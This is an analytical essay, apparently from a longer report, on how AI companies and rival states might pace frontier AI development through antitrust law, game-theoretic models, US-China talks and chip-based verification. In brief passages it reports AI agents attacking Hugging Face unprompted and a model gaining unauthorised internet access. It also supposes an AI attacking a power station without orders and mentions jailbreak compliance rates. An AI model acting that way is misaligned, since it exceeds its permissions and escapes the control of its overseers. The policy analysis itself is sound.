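Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors. He was also alarmed when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the website Hugging Face without being asked to. He wants progress slow enough for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to check that they have, but he doesn't propose to stop training models.

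First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including access to the training process. It committed to doing this regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. He also proposed agreements between governments.

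Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said AI development needed to slow down. Altman added that OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

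On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the consumers argue that this makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

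The complaint relies only on public statements and press reports. Stan explains that it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. It also cites Amodei's remark that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. If the court accepts this reasoning, a company that openly proposes restraint and raises the legal problem will have created evidence against itself. But companies often praise one another's ideas, and the consumers still have to show that these four agreed on something.

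Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and didn't depend on what any rival did.

### The exemption request

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps new competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360 reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. David Sacks, an investor who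 has advised Trump on AI, thought companies were already free to slow down on their own.

Congress had considered something narrower. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a limited exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But as of September, Congress had enacted no exemption, according to the *Buist* complaint. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses another bill, which would protect legitimate joint work on AI security risks.

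Antitrust experts were still debating the matter in mid-November. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. A company could, for example, ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as cover for standards that reduced competition. Another said that, because of the *Professional Engineers* case, agencies might not be able to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

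It is reasonable to suspect that a company calling for industry-wide rules wants to keep out newcomers, but a company caught in a race would want such rules too, so the call doesn't prove that the company is insincere. The content of the rules is better evidence. A safety test that costs $50 million takes 0.5% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A limit that applied only to the largest models would mostly restrain the leaders. Even so, an equal slowdown would help the leader stay ahead. Amodei himself argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

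Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse" but propose a structure for safety talks between the companies. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities, though he sees little chance of one soon.

### Slowing down alone

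Sacks is right about the law, because a company that decides by itself to slow down has not made an agreement. Whether its restraint would achieve anything depends on how its rivals respond.

In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, firms race to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, and the resources they put into speed can't go to safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, more firms make the race faster and more dangerous, because each devotes more of its resources to speed. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

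The simpler contest model also predicts a response, though a weak one. If A cuts its spending from 25 to 12.5, B does best by cutting from 25 to 22.9, because it no longer needs to spend as much to stay ahead. A's net gain falls from 25 to 22.9, while B's rises from 25 to 41.8. Slowing down alone would therefore benefit A only if the slower race reduced A's expected loss from a catastrophe by more than 2.1. In the basic version of the layoff model, by contrast, a firm that held back would not affect its rivals' choices.

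The Chicago model also explains why a company might race even if it expects the race to do it more harm than good. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth $300 billion, and the race has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the company $1 trillion. On average, it loses $50 billion by racing. If it drops out and the others carry on just as dangerously, it loses $200 billion on average, because it still faces the same risk but can no longer win the prize. Leaving would be better only if it cut the risk of catastrophe below 5%.

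The race among AI companies differs from the two basic cases because the companies compete for position and also expose everyone to a common danger. That danger would remain even if they shared the prize equally. A slowdown would help only if the companies used the time to make their systems safer.

The events of 2026 don't settle how rivals respond to a company that slows down alone. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators slowed it little, and other companies could copy it without falling behind. OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days. The two cases show that companies will hold back alone when they lose little by it or when the danger is inside their own buildings. Neither company gave up a long lead, so neither case tests the claim that competition makes holding back alone impossible.

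### Promises that depend on rivals

A cautious company fares worst when it holds back while its rivals go ahead. A conditional promise avoids this outcome, because if two competing companies each promise to halve their spending as long as the other does, neither risks being the only one to cut.

A contestant can still gain by cheating while the cheating stays hidden. One who secretly spends 25 nets 41.7 a year, 4.2 more than under restraint. Once the other finds out, both go back to spending 25, and the cheater nets 12.5 a year less than under restraint. Cheating therefore yields an overall gain only if it stays secret for more than three-quarters of the time the agreement would have lasted, which is over three years for a four-year agreement.

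The calculation that makes this look easy to prevent assumes a new prize of the same size every year. If a secret six-month lead let one company develop AI that kept it ahead permanently, the others would have no second chance. This is the breakout problem, and it is why outside evaluators matter. They can check whether a company is keeping its promise without showing its designs to competitors. They could also help prove in court that the promise existed.

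The companies' written safety policies also contain conditions, but some work in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI has since revised its safety rules.

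Anthropic originally promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In the February 2026 version, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. It promised a delay if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. So a company in second place would have less reason to stop than the leader, even if its models were just as dangerous.

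These clauses protect a careful company from bearing the whole burden of restraint. But a condition that lets companies relax when a rival is careless can lower standards throughout the industry. If four companies each promise to be as careful as the least careful of the others, a reckless release by one allows the other three to be just as reckless. Anthropic's June offer could raise standards instead, although a single refusal could block it.

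### How many rivals have to join?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate what happens in their layoff model when only some firms agree to hold back. Suppose M of the N firms choose the share of jobs to automate that gives them the highest joint profit. They still automate more than would be best for the whole industry, by

ℓ(1 − M/N)/k.

Here ℓ is the sales the industry loses per automated job, and k measures how steeply the cost of integrating AI rises. Members of the agreement consider each other's lost sales but ignore those of firms outside it. In the example of ten firms with 100 workers each, five members would automate 52.5 jobs each instead of 66.5. That is still 17.5 too many, and only an agreement among all ten firms would bring the number down to 35.

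The result is different if firms compete for a fixed prize. When five of ten contestants agree to maximise their joint gain, they act like one contestant facing five others. If the prize is 100, each outsider responds by raising its spending from 9 to 13.9. The table compares the two cases for ten rivals, using this prize for the contest.

| Rivals in the agreement | Layoff model: member's profit | Layoff model: outsider's profit | Contest: member nets | Contest: outsider nets |
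|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $5.12 million | | 1 |
| 3 | $5.14 million | $5.19 million | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | $5.21 million | $5.36 million | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | $5.42 million | $5.80 million | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 | $5.61 million | | 10 | |

In the layoff model, even a small group of firms gains by holding back, because its members preserve some of the customer demand that all firms share. In the contest, the group's members lose unless at least eight of the ten firms join. A partial agreement can therefore make sense for firms that are depleting a shared resource but hurt firms that are racing each other.

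In both models, staying outside an agreement on restraint pays better than joining it. In the layoff model, no group larger than three would hold together without enforcement. A firm that left a group of four would raise its profit from $5.17 million to $5.19 million, even after the remaining three had adjusted. In the contest model, a firm that left the full agreement would net 25 instead of 10.

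A few AI companies might overcome this, since they could watch each other closely and each would know that leaving could end the deal. But Anthropic's conditions require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop together, and an American exemption could not arrange that.

### Thousands of employers

Slowing the development of AI is different from limiting how much work ordinary firms delegate to it. A bank could keep replacing loan officers with existing AI systems even if every AI company paused development. A pause might still keep competition among employers from getting worse. In the layoff example, if a pause kept the more productive AI off the market, each firm would automate 31.5 jobs too many instead of 50.

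An agreement among employers would need far more members than one among AI companies. If 100 of 1,000 firms joined, each member would still automate 31.5 jobs too many, compared with almost 35 if none did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give several reasons why it is unlikely that every firm would join. A firm can gain by breaking its promise, and its layoffs do so little harm to any one rival that no rival has much reason to negotiate with it. Firms also can't see how much of a rival's work AI does, and a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI can't easily be made to reverse the change.

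A government has better information. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a tax authority can demand payroll records and audit what firms buy, so it could at least estimate how many jobs each firm has automated. Some limits would need less inspection. If the law made every lender wait a day before approving a loan, any borrower approved in ten minutes could report the lender.

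## Restraint among rival states

A state has no higher authority to which it can report a rival. If it suspects that the rival is arming, it usually arms too, which gives the rival more reason for its own suspicions.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Two states that are content with what they have can still end up in an arms race, because neither can be sure that the other is content.

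Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he measured by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The other is whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack.

Suppose state A spends an extra $100 million on its forces, and 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack. State B spends $50 million to offset A's new forces. If B's new forces can also attack, A spends another $25 million, B another $12.5 million, and so on, until they have spent about $200 million between them. If it takes $1.20 of defence to offset a dollar of attack, each response is larger than the last, going from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and the spending keeps growing. But if B can buy something that is useless for attack,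 such as a fortress, A has no reason to respond, and the race ends after B's first reply at either price.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states race | Races start but tend to settle |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors are a serious threat | Safest |

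Military AI probably belongs in the top row. Software that spots a missile launcher in a satellite picture helps an air force attack, and software that spots an incoming missile helps it defend, but a rival would struggle to tell which one a programmer was working on. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage, since cheap drones can overwhelm a defence and cheap interceptors can shoot down drones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects a state that controls a new model to put its military abilities to use within weeks. That would make restraint harder, because an army would have much less warning than the navies of the 1920s had and would need to prepare for what its rival might have next month.

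In intelligence work, the same AI system can serve both attack and defence. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model finds flaws in software. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A spy agency with the same list of bugs would know where to break in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends on whether repairs reach users before an attacker finds the flaws.

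Administration is different, because a country that lets AI systems assess taxes or decide benefit claims doesn't make its neighbours less safe, except to the extent that the savings pay for weapons. Its own people may have more to fear. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and that AI could end this dependence. Escaping that dependence is one of the motives for delegating to AI that exist even without a foreign rival, so an arms agreement wouldn't remove it.

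### When the gap matters more than the gain

An agreement that would make two states safer can still fail because one of them would gain more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states worry about such gaps because a friend today may be an enemy tomorrow. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k × (W − V).

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two gains. If a deal on AI is worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China, China's satisfaction is 6 − 4k. China accepts if k is below 1.5 and refuses if k is higher, even though it would be better off with the deal. If both gain the same amount, k makes no difference.

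Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China won't agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Grieco's formula suggests the gentler alternative of compensating China in other areas until the gains are closer to equal.

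Two replies to Grieco appeared in 1991. Duncan Snidal showed that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppose A gains 10 from a deal, B gains 6, and B cares only about how its gain compares with the others'. If A and B are the only states, B falls 4 behind and refuses. If there is a third state that gains nothing, B is 4 behind A but 6 ahead of the third state. Its average lead is 1, so it accepts. With ten states, eight of which gain nothing, B's average lead is 4.9.

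This helps less with the most advanced AI than with most other things states negotiate about. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded frontier laboratories and highly talented staff. Military drones are closer to Snidal's case, because many countries make or buy them.

Robert Powell replied that states fear a gap only if a rival could use it against them by force. Suppose A and B equally share something worth 100, and a lopsided deal would raise A's chance of winning a war over all of it from 50% to 60%. A could then expect to win 60 by going to war, minus its losses from fighting. If those losses were 5, A would net 55, more than the 50 it has now, so B should refuse the deal. If they were 20, A would net only 40, and B could safely accept.

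Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so on Powell's reasoning each could tolerate a large gap in AI. That would change if AI could find every hidden missile submarine or disable the other side's command system, because an attacker might then expect little retaliation. An agreement ruling out those uses could make later agreements on AI easier to reach.

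### Races with and without a finish line

A race can be a contest in which the first to finish gains a lasting advantage, as when the first company to file for a patent shuts out the others, or one in which rivals keep running only to stay level. Anthropic warns in one paper that calling the competition with China a race wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes it as a continuing contest for advantage. Yet in the same paper it hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, said the leading country in AI would shape the global order of the 21st century. These claims suggest a prize that lasts a long time, though perhaps not forever.

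The main reason to expect a finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But fast growth doesn't guarantee a lasting win. If two rival countries' AI doubles in ability every six months, a country three months behind stays three months behind, although the gap in ability keeps widening. For the win to last, the leader has to keep doubling its AI's ability in less time than the follower does, or use its lead to stop the follower, for example by disabling the follower's data centres.

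Restraint is much easier when the race has no finish line. Suppose mutual restraint saves each state $10 billion a year, and a state that cheats gains $30 billion in the year before its rival notices, after which both go back to racing. Cheating loses money if the agreement would otherwise have lasted more than three years. Now suppose crossing a finish line first is worth $10 trillion. A year of secret work that raises a state's chance of winning by only five percentage points is then worth $500 billion, or 50 years of savings. This is the most severe form of the breakout problem, so inspectors have to catch the cheat before its lead becomes decisive.

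In a race for parity, a freeze at current levels keeps the trailing state behind for as long as the agreement lasts. But if that state expects to lose the race for good, a freeze saves it from defeat, so it has more reason than the leader to accept. Goldstein and Salib's claim about China is therefore most convincing if Chinese leaders expect a long contest or think they can still win.

The winner of the race may also lose control of its own AI, in which case no state should want to win. The game is then a stag hunt, to which Jervis compared the security dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. The numbers below illustrate this.

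| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A −10, B 6 |
| **A races** | A 6, B −10 | A 2, B 2 |

Each state's best outcome is now restraint by both, and each would race only out of fear that the other will. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it is at least 75% sure that B will too. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence would be enough. Wagman (2026) makes essentially the stag-hunt argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She says restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Because trust won't supply that confidence, she proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin thinks the American companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, as he writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But the worry he describes,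 that a rival would take advantage of a company that slowed down alone, also arises in a stag hunt.

### Does talk of a race cause the race?

In a stag hunt, states that expect a race will get one. Several critics think this is happening with AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that the danger comes from people who see their country as locked in competition with others, and objects to Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's view of China as an existential threat. The journalist Shultz (2026), in an article titled *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

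Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay lend some support to the criticism. Amodei called for a slower pace but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Governments protect strategic infrastructure and seldom let foreigners inspect it, so describing AI this way could make verification harder.

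A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The letter acknowledges that the study was about the public, not leaders.

Amodei's change of mind shows that expectations can shift. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei considered it impossible to slow AI because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he was arguing for a slowdown, for reasons unrelated to China becoming friendlier.

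The critics go too far if they mean that the race exists only because people talk about it. The US export controls are real, and so are the Chinese army's purchases. If leaders on either side would rather race alone than hold back together, kinder language won't change their choice. Some of the critics also have interests of their own. The Chinese government would benefit if the United States dropped its export controls, and the Global Times, which collected the researchers' comments, is a Chinese state newspaper. Anthropic's motives have also drawn suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a pause in June only days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public.

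### The case for a democratic lead

The opposite view is that the race is real and democracies should win it, or at least stay well ahead. Anthropic, which makes the fullest case for this view, argues that the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it, and that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, track ethnic minorities and break into foreign computers. Anthropic also thinks Chinese laboratories take less care over safety. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. When a US government centre tested models using a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

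Another argument is that a lead leaves time for caution. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to push companies in both countries to release models sooner and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. The contest model partly supports this. In the model, two equal rivals for a $100 prize spend $25 each. If one rival's dollar does as much as three of the other's, each spends only $18.75, because the weaker rival is less likely to win and the stronger one can stay ahead while spending less.

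In a passage that Shultz quotes, Amodei writes that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over those in authoritarian countries. If American companies were six months ahead and began working at half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after a year. A lead of 24 months would last four years. Once the lead was gone, the Americans would have to speed up again or persuade China to slow down too.

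But Anthropic wants the United States to gain such a lead mainly through tighter export controls. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and another that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Amodei fears that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Chinese military leaders could fear the same from an American lead, and controls meant to allow more time for safety would then give China a reason to hurry.

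Anthropic replies that talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead. This is plausible if China then concludes that it can't win, but less so if Grieco is right that a large gap makes a state refuse talks. Anthropic also profits when its Chinese competitors lack chips, which doesn't refute its argument but does mean that its estimates deserve as much scrutiny as the Global Times's claims.

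Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) objects to Amodei's June proposal that democracies coordinate their rules, share chips among themselves and restrict their adversaries' access. Ryan argues that an AI-designed disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that the coalition can't inspect countries it excludes. The nuclear age produced alliances but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which included rivals and provided for inspections. Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks helping to set the standards. But broad membership wouldn't by itself solve the two-country problem, because a treaty with 150 members does little for either superpower if the other stays out.

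### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and their governments planned talks on AI for September. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. It advised against expecting a treaty, but hoped the two sides would compare their worries about losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate its pace. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Xi visited the United States later that month, the US government announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

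A hotline is a modest step, but it suits a security dilemma. If an AI system attacks a foreign power station without orders, the state that built it can explain what happened before the other state retaliates. Neither side has to give up any of its lead. The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways to verify them.

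Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

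An unwritten promise to keep people involved has some value, because generals have their own reasons to honor it where a mistake could start a war. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The temptation to automate is greater where seconds count, as in shooting down drones, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing every target to just switching the system on.

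On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because neither superpower has joined, the agreement can't reassure either of them, though the alerts could still help everyone who receives them.

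The United Nations has a separate process for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. A group of government experts has discussed them since 2017, and its latest mandate was to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in 2026. The group decides by consensus, so one military power can block a text that all the others accept. Support is much wider in the General Assembly, where 166 states voted for further consultations in December 2024 and only three, including Russia, voted against. But such votes aren't binding, and most of the 166 would give up little by limiting these weapons because they have little prospect of leading in them.

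### Amodei's ladder

Amodei's proposals for restraint between states range from bans on narrow uses of AI to a limit on how fast AI improves itself. The least ambitious is a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons for terrorism, which Shultz reports that Amodei thinks the United States and China could probably sign. It should be the easiest to agree on because neither country would improve its rank by helping terrorists. But Ryan recalls that negotiators spent a decade on a way to verify the existing ban on biological weapons, and that the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

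A more ambitious agreement would have the United States and China coordinate the pace of AI development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks such an agreement, so China would have to accept both a slower pace and fewer chips.

The top rung is a limit on how quickly AI may improve AI. So far Amodei has proposed this as legislation for AI companies, not as a treaty. After training a new leading model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop better ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the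 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement is six generations of models away. Six waits would then add 12 weeks at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each, if companies didn't make up the time elsewhere.

A treaty that imposed an equal waiting period would slow the leader and the follower alike, so it would preserve the gap that Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject. Under a ceiling on ability or on the size of training runs, the leader would have to stop when it reached the ceiling, and the follower could catch up. China might therefore prefer a ceiling, and the United States a waiting period.

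### Counting chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main provision would limit the scale of AI training. It would also restrict dangerous research, but people could go on using today's safe applications. Because the parties don't trust one another, much of the plan deals with verification.

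Computing power is the easiest thing to verify. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling draw a kilowatt, 100,000 chips use 100 megawatts. Inspectors could compare factory records with the chips they find in declared buildings.

The parties wouldn't have to find every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips but hides another 20,000, and a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips three months to train. The hidden chips would need 15 months, which gives the other side time to notice. But if researchers found a way to train the same model with a fifth of the computing, the hidden chips would need only three months. The parties would therefore have to lower the ceiling as methods improved. A ban on research into better methods would be far harder to check than a count of chips,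 because researchers can come up with ideas without a data centre.

Counting chips doesn't reveal how they are used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on the development and use of AI in data centres within a few years. In one scheme, engineers would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres, and the parties would build a shared data centre that both had checked and that could run computations without exposing private data. This could ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets.

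The prospects are worse for AI in mobile devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons will face severe political obstacles, since few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones.

| Limit | What a foreign inspector could check | How quickly a state could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory output, sales, buildings and electricity use | Months or years |
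| Size of training runs | Records from devices in declared data centres | Weeks or months |
| Waiting period before AI improves AI | What a company does with a model inside its own data centre | At once |
| An officer approves each target | Very little | Minutes |
| An official decides each benefit claim | Very little | Minutes |

The last two rows matter most for delegation. An inspector can count drones and even watch an officer press a button, but can't tell from this whether the officer or the AI made the decision. An officer who approves 600 targets in an hour has six seconds for each and is probably accepting whatever the system proposes. Even if the officer did make the decisions, a software update could hand them to the AI that same evening. A limit on chips also wouldn't stop an army or a ministry from handing more decisions to the AI it already had.

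Armies could instead limit something visible, such as the number of armed drones each side keeps near a border. That would reduce the damage from a sudden attack, whether a person or a program ordered it, but it would not help keep officers in charge.

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to check whether a human official decides benefit claims, since automating those decisions makes no other state less safe. People in the country have better reasons and better means to check. A law could give anyone who is refused a benefit the right to meet the official responsible and hear the reasons, and an official who had never read the file would have trouble explaining them.
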